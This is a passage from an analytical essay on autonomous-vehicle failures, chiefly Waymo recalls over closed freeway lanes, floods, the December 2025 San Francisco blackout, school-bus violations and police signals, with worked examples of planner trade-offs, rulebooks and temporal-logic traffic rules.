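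The department's main example was a group of three cars that entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, but accounts of the date conflict. Department spokesman Jonathan Groveman gave it as November 5 in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, placed the event in the previous week, which fits November 9. November 5 is the only date an official has explicitly linked to Burlingame. If that date is right, two groups of three cars entered closed lanes within five days, and the first group is among the eight. Otherwise, Burlingame was the November 9 event. Either way, three cars drove into a coned-off lane after Waymo had tried to keep its fleet away from such places.

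Waymo filed the second recall on November 19. It covers 4,488 cars, including some with the sixth-generation driving system as well as the fifth, so the company does not think the problem is limited to its older equipment. Waymo was still developing the final remedy at the end of November. In the interim it stopped driverless freeway trips, a measure that Tiền Phong reports was in place on every car by November 11.

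| Correction | Date | Next reported entries |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary freeway limits, then better awareness of closures | from April 20 | seven cars, May 18 |
| New software, closure checks and more remote assistance | June 16 to 29 | eight cars, October 1 to November 6 |
| Narrower operating domain | November 6 | three cars, November 9 |
| No driverless freeway trips | by November 11 | none |

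The calculation of how fast a company can shorten its list of hazards assumed that every fix works. Here the first three fixes did not work, and only withdrawing from freeways did. The first three may still have reduced how many times the cars entered closed lanes. Checking this would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly before and after each fix.

Waymo's total mileage is a poor substitute for that number because few trips meet a closed freeway lane. The company serves over half a million trips a week, so it carried out roughly 2.9 million between October 1 and November 9, or about 260,000 for each entry. If one trip in 10,000 met a closure, the cars went wrong at about one closure in 26; if one in 1,000 did, the rate was about one in 260.

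### Failures that repeat across a fleet

The two recalls describe 24 entries, 15 of which happened on three days: five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. The total is probably higher, because Waymo wrote that it had also considered "other events" in May. Cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place until someone intervenes or the crew leaves. At Burlingame, for example, three cars entered the same closure. Human drivers also make mistakes at badly marked closures, but they differ in eyesight, attention and experience, so they are less likely to all make the same one.

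Because the cars in a fleet share software, a rare situation is riskier than its average rate implies. Suppose a confusing layout appears on one night in 100, and 20 driverless cars pass it. If the software always misreads that layout, the average is one entry every five nights, but all 20 entries happen within a few hours on the same night. A short test would probably miss that night. But the shared software and network also let the operator warn the whole fleet after the first entry. In the spring, five Waymo cars made such entries in one day in Phoenix and seven did in the Bay Area, which suggests that Waymo did not warn its fleet quickly enough.

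The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that none of the 11 autumn entries caused a collision or an injury. This is weak evidence that such entries are harmless, because even if a quarter of them ended in a collision, a run of 11 without one would occur about 4% of the time. The risk also depends on how many workers are present and how close they stand to the open gap.

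### Not seen, misread or ranked too low

At least three failures could send a car into a closed lane. The perception software might not detect the cones or signs. It might detect them but misidentify which lane they close. Or it might identify the closed lane correctly, but the planner might give more weight to another factor and select that lane anyway.

An example with a simplified planner shows why these are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a truck is drifting towards a car travelling beside a closed lane. The planner assigns a collision a penalty of 100 points, so staying in place, with a 2% chance of a collision, has an expected penalty of 2 points. Moving between the cones avoids the truck but adds a penalty of 10 points multiplied by the software's confidence that the lane is closed.

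If the software is 90% confident that the lane is closed, the expected penalty for entering is 9 points and the car stays where it is. If the cameras miss most of the cones and confidence falls to 10%, the expected penalty is only 1 point, so the car enters. It also enters if the software detects every cone but mistakes the row for a divider between two open lanes. If engineers set the penalty for entering a closed lane at 2 points instead of 10, the expected penalty is 1.8 points even at 90% confidence, so the car enters although the software has classified the lane correctly. Real planners also consider many other factors.

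Waymo wrote that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp signs, which supports a recognition error. The cars may have missed the signs or failed to interpret them correctly. For the Bay Area, Waymo gave two explanations, a priority error and a recognition error, joined by "and/or". It left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank both in its June 17 filing with NHTSA and in July. The remedy covers both errors, which suggests either that engineers found both or that they could not rule one out.

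No filing lists misreading as a separate failure, but it fits the Bay Area events well. The cars drove between the cones instead of through them, so the software had probably detected them as objects to avoid. It either did not recognize that the cones together formed a barrier or gave that fact too little weight. Tiền Phong reports that in the autumn entries, the cars did not correctly identify the closed lanes. This also suggests a recognition failure, but the newspaper's paraphrase does not show whether the software missed the cones or misunderstood them.

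Premise 2 predicts that a vehicle will fail to recognise an unusual layout, but not that it will rank a closure too low. A causal model might help with misreading, because it could represent why a crew put the cones there, but it would not help if the cameras missed the cones.

The autumn entries also make it harder to say whether work zones are one hazard or many. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if existing fixes would not have prevented it. The June software did not prevent the autumn failures, so they count as new. Waymo described the first defect as involving freeway construction zones and the second as involving closed freeway lanes. The second description is broader, since a patrol car parked across a lane closes it without any cones, signs or roadworks. A manager might record "freeway closures" as one hazard, but the software may have to handle many different ones.

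### Pits and wet concrete

Other fleets have had trouble with roadworks where the road surface was missing or unfinished. In August 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into wet concrete on a San Francisco street and got stuck. City officials said cones marked the site and workers with flags stood at each end of the block. In August 2025 a Baidu Apollo Go robotaxi with a passenger on board fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. News reports said the passenger was unhurt.

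A pit is harder to detect than an object of the same size, because the sensors have to detect missing road surface. The near edge hides most of the pit from a sensor mounted 2 metres above the road. By similar triangles, the height of the visible strip of the far wall is h × w / d, where h is the sensor's height, w the width of the pit and d the distance to its near edge. For a pit 3 metres wide and 30 metres ahead, that is 2 × 3 / 30 = 0.2 metres. Wet concrete is even harder to detect by shape, because its surface is as flat as the road around it. In both cases the cones and barriers are the main warning, so the vehicle again has to work out what they mean.

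### Training on work zones

Public research suggests that training on examples helps a great deal with detecting work zones and less with driving through them. For *ROADWork* (2025), Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues collected images and videos of work zones in US cities and labelled the cones, barriers, signs, vehicles and workers in them. General-purpose detectors, which search an image for any object a user names, performed badly. Detectors trained on the labelled images scored 32.2 points higher in average precision, a measure out of 100 that rewards finding every object without false alarms. General vision-language models also described the scenes poorly until the researchers trained them on the dataset.

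This result supports premise 2 fairly directly. Internet-scale pretraining, which presumably includes many pictures of traffic cones, was a poor substitute for examples of work zones. The result also shows that training on such examples can reduce the weakness.

Ghosh and colleagues then had a model predict, from the camera image, where the human driver went. When the model also received information about the work-zone objects, 53.6% of its predicted goals lay within half a degree of the correct direction, 9.9 percentage points more than without it. Half a degree is a strict standard, equal to about 44 centimetres at 50 metres, so a prediction that missed it could still be in the right lane. The comparison is useful mainly because the road ahead was the same in both cases, which isolates the value of understanding the cones and signs.

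*Work Zones Challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) tested whether vision-language models could plan a path through work zones. The mainstream models it tested failed to produce a correct path in 68.0% of cases. The researchers grouped the failures by computer, had people check the groups, and identified eight recurring patterns.

The researchers used these failures to build a system called REACT-Drive. A vision-language model turns each past failure into a written constraint and a short program that calculates a path. When the car meets a new scene, the system retrieves the most similar past failures and applies their constraints and code. With Qwen2.5-VL, a widely used model, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path was about a third of what it was without REACT-Drive. Planning took 0.58 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 17 metres. The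 researchers also ran the system on a real car in 15 work-zone scenarios.

The researchers drew the eight patterns from one dataset, so the list leaves out any kind of failure that never occurred there. The retrieval step has the same limit, because it depends on finding a past failure that resembles the new scene.

Average distance from the human path also doesn't show which side of the cones the car is on, which matters most in a work zone. A plan that strays half a metre from the human path but stays in the open lane has about the same error as one that strays half a metre the other way and clips the cones.

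## Floods, power cuts and other disasters

A storm or a power cut affects every car in a district within the same few hours, whereas a closed lane affects only the cars that reach it. Storms and power cuts also often take away things the cars rely on, such as traffic lights, phone networks and passable roads. Stopping does more harm during a disaster, when a robotaxi waiting at a junction can block an ambulance or a road out of the city rather than just delay a few drivers.

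### One cause, many cars

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Average failure rates don't show it, whether the cause is a disaster or a closed lane that the whole fleet misreads. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis, and each is stuck in a traffic lane 0.1% of the time. If the cars get stuck independently, the chance of finding ten or more stuck at once is below one in ten million. If they get stuck only in a blackout that stops the whole fleet for one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but all 800 are stuck at once.

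With n cars, each stuck with probability p, the variance of the number stuck at once is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

where r is the correlation between any two cars. It is 0 if the cars fail independently and 1 if they all fail together. Real fleets lie somewhere in between, but even a small correlation matters. With 800 cars, a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance nine times as large as it would be for independent cars, and with 4,000 cars it makes it 41 times as large. Premise 1 is therefore stronger for disasters than average rates suggest, and it gets stronger as fleets grow.

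A company's experience also looks broader than it is when many events share a cause. For example, a fleet that passes thousands of dark traffic lights in one evening has experienced only one blackout.

### Cars in floodwater

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Another empty Waymo had become stuck in floodwater in the city earlier that month. Neither incident injured anyone.

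Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. It said that on higher-speed roads, the cars might slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable.

This case does not fit premise 2 well. Koopman gives a flooded road as an example of a situation far from the training data, but the software detected the hazard and then chose the wrong response. Slowing down is right for a puddle, but the water's surface hides its depth, so a flood can look like a puddle. The software may have misjudged the depth, or the engineers may have set the threshold for stopping too high. Waymo left the cause field on the form blank, as it did in the first construction-zone recall.

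The interim limits on where and in what weather the cars could drive took effect the same day. On May 11, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the company still had to describe a final remedy in an amended report. Waymo was working on more software safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Six months later, the newspaper's *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) mentioned those safeguards again but did not report a finished version.

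Despite the interim limits, a Waymo later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that the company paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in May. Limits based on weather and maps work only if the operator knows in time where water will collect.

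On November 18 a storm dropped 2.31 inches of rain on downtown San Francisco, which averages 2.6 inches in all of November. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but at least five got stuck in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One stopped with a passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, at the flooded junction of Fell Street and Masonic Avenue. Staff needed half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane. Waymo suspended service shortly after 11 a.m.

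Fell and Masonic are ordinary city streets, so limits written for higher-speed roads may not have applied there. In April a car drove on when it should have stopped, but the complaint in November was that cars stood still and blocked the road. It is unclear how many cars had stopped out of caution and how many the water had disabled. If caution was the main reason, making the cars stop sooner for water would make failures like April's less likely but blocked roads more likely. At Oak and Cole Streets, a Waymo stood in the lane with the least water, which other drivers needed.

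As the next storms approached, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on November 23, after several days of talks with the city. It said it wanted to keep the streets clear for emergency crews.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from remote staff and waits for their answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

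Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service. San Francisco replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which included records from the city's emergency services. The following timeline combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First dark signals; Waymo's cars cope |
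| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is in the way of other crews |
| about 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| about 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters leave for a building fire; a Waymo blocks one of the crews |
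| about 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stuck cars |

The reports peaked after the suspension because ending the service prevents new trips but does not move cars that are already stuck.

At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrongly count these stops as cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it doesn't show how often a dark signal stopped a car.

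People had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo's spokesperson said there were 62 such retrievals. The company said emergency crews moved two cars, but the city found at least four incidents in which crews had to move one.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, one of which was 41 minutes late. The city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city acknowledges it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. It also believes it missed many incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency.

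The hotline problem had already occurred on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That fits the 7,000 signals the cars did pass. But the cars requested help because their software was uncertain, and they were designed to wait in the road for an answer. KQED reported 70 remote staff for about 3,000 cars nationwide, which works only if the cars seldom need help at the same time.

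In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written in the days after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated about other explanations: the cars might have lost their wireless connection, their software might have rejected the staff's suggestions, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's later account supports a backlog but does not describe how the company ordered the requests. The order matters because, as Smith noticed, some robotaxis were blocking others, and helping a blocked car achieves nothing until the car in front moves.

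### Telling the cars about the blackout

Waymo has since started alerting its staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this should work. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 1,000 is dark, and that the software also mistakes one lit signal in 1,000 for a dark one. When a signal looks dark, the chance that it really is dark is only about 50%, so it makes sense to ask a person. In a blackout that puts out 90% of the signals, the chance is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001), or about 99.99%. The camera evidence is the same in both cases, so the software needs to know about the blackout before it can stop asking.

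This modestly supports premise 3, since information about a cause can replace many examples. But here people supplied the information, after watching requests from the whole fleet. Fewer checks also mean fewer chances to catch a mistake, for instance at a junction where the lights are out and a police officer is directing traffic, as happened that night.

Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had also improved staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and begun to rank problems by urgency. It would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software, according to KQED. It also declined to disclose how long stuck cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA. Since July 1, 2026, state law has required operators to staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

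### The Fourth of July

Three days after that deadline, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. The city and Waymo had planned for it, including a geofence, a virtual boundary that keeps the cars out of an area. Dozens of Waymo cars still got stuck in traffic. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some ran out of battery power, and that a few removals took three to four hours because tow trucks could not get through the same congestion.

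Many people near the gridlock lost phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Koopman told the station that a car without communications cannot get help. It is unclear whether the Waymo cars also lost their connections. Waymo blamed the gridlock on "extreme traffic congestion".

Where Lake Street meets Arguello, one Waymo became disabled and others queued up behind it, according to San Francisco Chronicle reporting cited in SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). It took human drivers a while to work out that they had to overtake the whole queue. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, says in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) that if the first car in a line does not know what to do, the ones behind it become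 "paperweights". Waiting behind a stopped vehicle is usually sensible for a single car, but a line of robotaxis that all do this can block a street.

The blackout updates could do little on July 4 because the traffic lights had not failed. Under Li and colleagues' rule for counting failures, the July 4 failure was therefore a new one. The fire department would still have faced a street full of stopped cars, as in December.

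Four days later NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about driverless cars that drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. He called these failures a "functional insufficiency" and denied that they were rare edge cases, according to Chang's *Executive Director's Report* (2026).

### Earthquakes, wildfires and evacuation

None of these events involved an evacuation order, so they give only indirect evidence about larger disasters. They do show that outcomes depend heavily on advance warning and on how the operator uses it.

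| Event | Warning | Waymo's service beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut, December 20, 2025 | none | normal | 1,593 long stops |
| Fireworks, July 4, 2026 | months | running, with an area closed to it | dozens of cars stuck |
| Storm, November 18, 2026 | hours | running with fewer cars | at least five cars stuck |
| Storms from November 23, 2026 | days | suspended | no cars in service |

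Withdrawing the fleet in advance works for hurricanes, which forecasters usually track for days. Wildfires can give far less warning, and earthquakes almost none. San Francisco's emergency planners expect a major earthquake to start fires from gas leaks and destroy roads that ambulances and evacuees need. The planners want operators to be able to move their cars out of the way quickly.

Failures that have so far come mostly one at a time could also happen together in an earthquake, and a plan that handles each one separately may not handle them all at once. Blackout warnings and remote assistance both need a working network. Tow trucks need open roads, and depots need electricity, which Waymo's facilities lost in December.

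Waymo says it has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call, and that it has trained over 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. In its answer to the state about the power cut, Waymo mentions no drill in which a fleet has to clear a district. The company also argued that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the state's new rules to address.

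The city disagreed. SFMTA asked the state to require operators to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, consult local agencies on the plans, test them in joint exercises, update them as the service grows, and disclose where and for how long their cars get stuck. After July 4, Mayor Daniel Lurie went further and asked that companies prove four things before operating at major events: that their cars will not stay stranded in traffic lanes, that they can adjust the service in real time, that they will share operating information with the city, and that tests have shown them to be ready. The last demand applies premise 4 to disasters. An exercise could check whether staff answer the hotline and can clear a street, but staging a citywide loss of power, phones and roads would be much harder.

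In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

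Meanwhile, the city barred robotaxis from the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. for three days during Fleet Week, a naval celebration in October 2026, but still let ordinary taxis in, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Such a ban is a reasonable way to avoid a traffic jam at a festival, but it would do much more harm in an evacuation, when people without cars of their own may need the rides. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have urged planners to allow for mass dependence on driverless cars. If many residents came to rely on them, an operator that withdrew its fleet to clear the streets would leave those residents without a way out.

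## Police signals, school buses and the ranking of traffic rules

An evacuation can also require a car to break ordinary traffic law. On August 30, 2025, a grass fire closed Interstate 280 in both directions near Woodside, California. Highway patrol officers escorted stranded southbound drivers the wrong way along the freeway, back to an exit. One of the stranded vehicles was a Waymo, and an officer had to take control of it, according to The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025).

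Two valid rules conflicted there: never drive against traffic, and follow a police officer's instructions. A driver who knows both rules still has to decide which one takes priority and for how long. Many unusual scenes are hard for this reason, even when every object is in plain view.

### Stopping for a bus without blocking it

All 50 US states forbid drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped and extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, according to an NHTSA statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026).

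On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered round the front of the bus and drove away down its left side. It passed close to children who were getting off, then passed the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In its *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and concluded that others had very likely done the same thing before.

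In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its software has features to keep its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. These features could conflict with the rule to stay stopped for a school bus. If the software determined that a waiting car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, the car could drive on while the stop arm was still out.

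These features existed before the problem, which began with a software release of August 20, 2025. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo did not say which predictions went wrong, but a hypothetical example shows how such a change could have this effect. Suppose the planner treats the car as blocking a bus if the bus has more than a 30% chance of pulling away. For a bus with its arm out, the old method puts that chance at 5% and the new one puts it at 40%. The car now drives on, although the rules about stop arms and blocking buses have not changed.

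Two faults had to coincide. The software wrongly concluded that the car was blocking a priority vehicle, and it ranked that conclusion above the stop arm. The ranking was presumably wrong before September too, but it did no harm while the software rarely reached that false conclusion. Waymo wrote that the car "reasoned that it should proceed", which was a sensible inference from what the software had concluded about the scene. Premise 3 has to account for the fact that reasoning from a false belief can lead a car to do something that a simpler rule would have prevented.

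Waymo's fix changed the ranking so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. The company installed the fix between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 cars, on December 10.

### Violations after the remedy

The defect probably explains only some of the violations in Austin, Texas. The school district had counted 20 by the day Waymo filed, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect. At least eight of the violations therefore either had another cause or had not yet reached Waymo as citations it could match to the defect. The district recorded four more between December 11 and January 12, after every car had the remedy. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a car on January 12 stopped correctly and drove on only after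 a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. Changing the priority of the stop arm could not have prevented that violation, because the car had the wrong information about whether the rule applied.

Human drivers pass Austin's school buses far more often than Waymo's cars do. Travis Pickford, the school district's assistant police chief, told FOX 7 Austin that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations, but that about 98% of the drivers who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. Pickford's comparison with Waymo is harsh on the company if each car counts as a driver, since its 24 violations may have involved nearly as many cars. The comparison is fairer as a measure of learning, because one ticket seems to change most people's behaviour, whereas Waymo received more violations even after updating the software on every car.

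To help with training data, the district also lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers in early December 2025. Waymo brought two cars and worked there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that two or three more violations followed (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

The Austin session did not properly test whether retraining can fail, though Koopman may be right that it can. The next violations came within days or weeks, and Waymo told FOX 7 Austin in January that it was still reviewing what it had learned, so the recordings may not have affected the cars' software by then. Waymo said the session collected data on light patterns and conditions, which could help a car recognise that a bus has its signals on. But seven buses in a car park would teach it little about when it is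 blocking a bus in traffic.

In a memo of November 20, the district had also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused this much simpler measure, which would have narrowed the cars' operating domain. A restriction of the same kind later stopped the entries into closed freeway lanes.

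On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents the agency has identified happened after the remedy, and it wants to know what caused them, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA is keeping the totals confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, and the trend is hard to judge without them. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 21 in the following year, most would have come after the remedy even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than 80%.

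Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Austin's schools have been open for roughly 20 weeks since then, so the earlier rate of about one violation a week would have produced about 20 more. All 519 of the district's buses carry cameras that catch passing cars, so if there were truly no violations in Austin, that would be a large improvement. A lack of citations would be weaker evidence in cities where buses don't have these cameras.

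### An officer hidden by traffic

On May 8, 2026, a Waymo stopped at a junction when one of the officers directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of Waymo's filing for recall 26E087 on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies. The Straits Times confirms the main point, that the car had followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer.

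AutoSpies infers that the car's software did not retain the order once the officer was out of sight. That fits the sequence of events, but the software might instead have kept the order in memory and given it less weight than the fact that the junction appeared clear.

If a passing vehicle hides the officer from view, the disappearance is weak evidence that the order has ended. Suppose officers stay at a junction for another 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that one has left during a five-second interruption is 1 − e^(−5/1800), or about 0.3%. After ten minutes without a sighting, it is 28%, and staying put becomes harder to justify. A car that never let an order lapse could block a junction long after the police had left, which would add to the kind of obstruction San Francisco had during its power cut.

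The officer's signal was also evidence about traffic that the car could not detect. People who direct traffic often stand where they can see round obstacles, so a raised hand may mean that something is coming. The car moved off when the junction looked clear, relying on its own sensors where the officer probably knew more.

Waymo began updating the cars in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on November 6. It filed the recall on the same day as its recall over closed freeway lanes, and both covered the same cars.

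### A gap in a police line

On the day Waymo finished that update, one of its cars tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or hold all lanes so that crews can clear the road ahead, in this case of debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter writes that the car approached the stopped traffic near John Daly Boulevard, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. Rivers reports that it also drove briefly on the shoulder. Several officers used their vehicles to block it, and it stayed back with the other traffic. When Police1 published *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, the highway patrol had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident.

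A traffic break is hard to recognise because no sign or signal states it. Flashing lights on a police car at the roadside usually mean that drivers should slow down or move over as they pass. In a traffic break, the same lights mean that nobody should pass, and drivers can tell the difference only from the patrol cars' position and movement. The Waymo may have treated the patrol cars as slow or stopped vehicles that it could go round, but the company has published no explanation.

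In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls encountering a traffic break for the first time after moving to California. The manoeuvre was confusing, but it seemed natural to slow down and stay behind a police car that was swerving across the lanes with its lights on. Hogan could infer what the police wanted from what they were doing. A list of rules would not include that inference unless somebody had written an entry for traffic breaks.

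### Rulebooks

Traffic law already ranks some of its instructions. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds many countries but not the United States, puts an authorised officer's directions above traffic lights, signs and road markings. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy expressed such a ranking mathematically in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

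In their scheme, a rule is a function r that gives every possible course of events x a violation score r(x). The score is zero if the car complies, and it grows with the seriousness of the breach. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. A course of events x is at least as good as another, y, if this condition holds:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-ranked rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y)

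In other words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two paths on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Engineers can also leave some pairs of rules unranked. The condition may then fail both for x against y and for y against x, which leaves the two paths unranked until someone adds a priority. This lets a company write a general rulebook and refine it for each country.

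Suppose a car is waiting at a green light while an officer holds up a hand to stop it, and a van is waiting behind. The planner considers three paths, with these violation scores:

| Rule, highest priority first | Wait | Move up 3 m | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions (impact speed, m/s) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obey officers (metres past the line) | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Obey traffic lights (metres past the line on red) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
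| Do not delay others (seconds) | 30 | 30 | 0 |

All three paths tie on collisions. Waiting has the lowest score on obeying officers, so the planner chooses it without considering the van's 30-second delay. A planner that added up the scores would give waiting 30 points and driving on 20, so the van would drive past the officer.

Now suppose the van is still approaching and its driver has braked too late. If the car waits, the van will hit it at 5 metres per second, but three metres of extra room would prevent the collision. Waiting is now the worst option under the top rule. Moving up and driving on tie under that rule, but moving up is better under the next one because the car goes less far past the officer's line. The car therefore moves up, which is a sensible exception that nobody wrote into the rulebook.

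If a passing truck hides the officer and the software treats the order as over, every path scores zero on the second rule. The paths then tie on the first three rules, so the van's delay decides between them and the car drives on. The ranking is correct, but the software applied it to a misjudged situation. Something like this may have happened on May 8.

Strict ranking also handles small probabilities poorly. Moving usually carries a slightly higher risk of collision than standing still, so if the top rule is to minimize that risk exactly, the car may never set off at a green light. Engineers can ignore risks below some threshold, but to choose it they must decide how much danger to accept in exchange for making progress, which is the kind of trade-off that ranking was supposed to avoid.

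### Traffic law in logic

Rules must be precise before a rulebook can rank them, and statutes rarely are. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German motorway rules into formulas that a computer can check against a recorded or planned drive. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) did the same for junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Translating a rule means settling questions that the law leaves open. For example, German law forbids a driver to brake hard without a compelling reason when another vehicle is following, and a formula has to define "hard" and list the reasons that count as compelling.

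Temporal logic suits police signals because it can express how long an order lasts. An officer's stop signal might become:

G(stop → (¬cross W release))

Here G means "at all times", ¬ means "not", and W means "until, if ever". Under the formula, whenever an officer signals stop, the car must not cross the line until a release comes, and must never cross if none does. Losing sight of the officer is not a release, so a car that tracked the order correctly and obeyed the formula would have stayed put on May 8. It would also wait forever if the officer left without waving it on, so engineers have to decide what else counts as a release and how the car could detect it.

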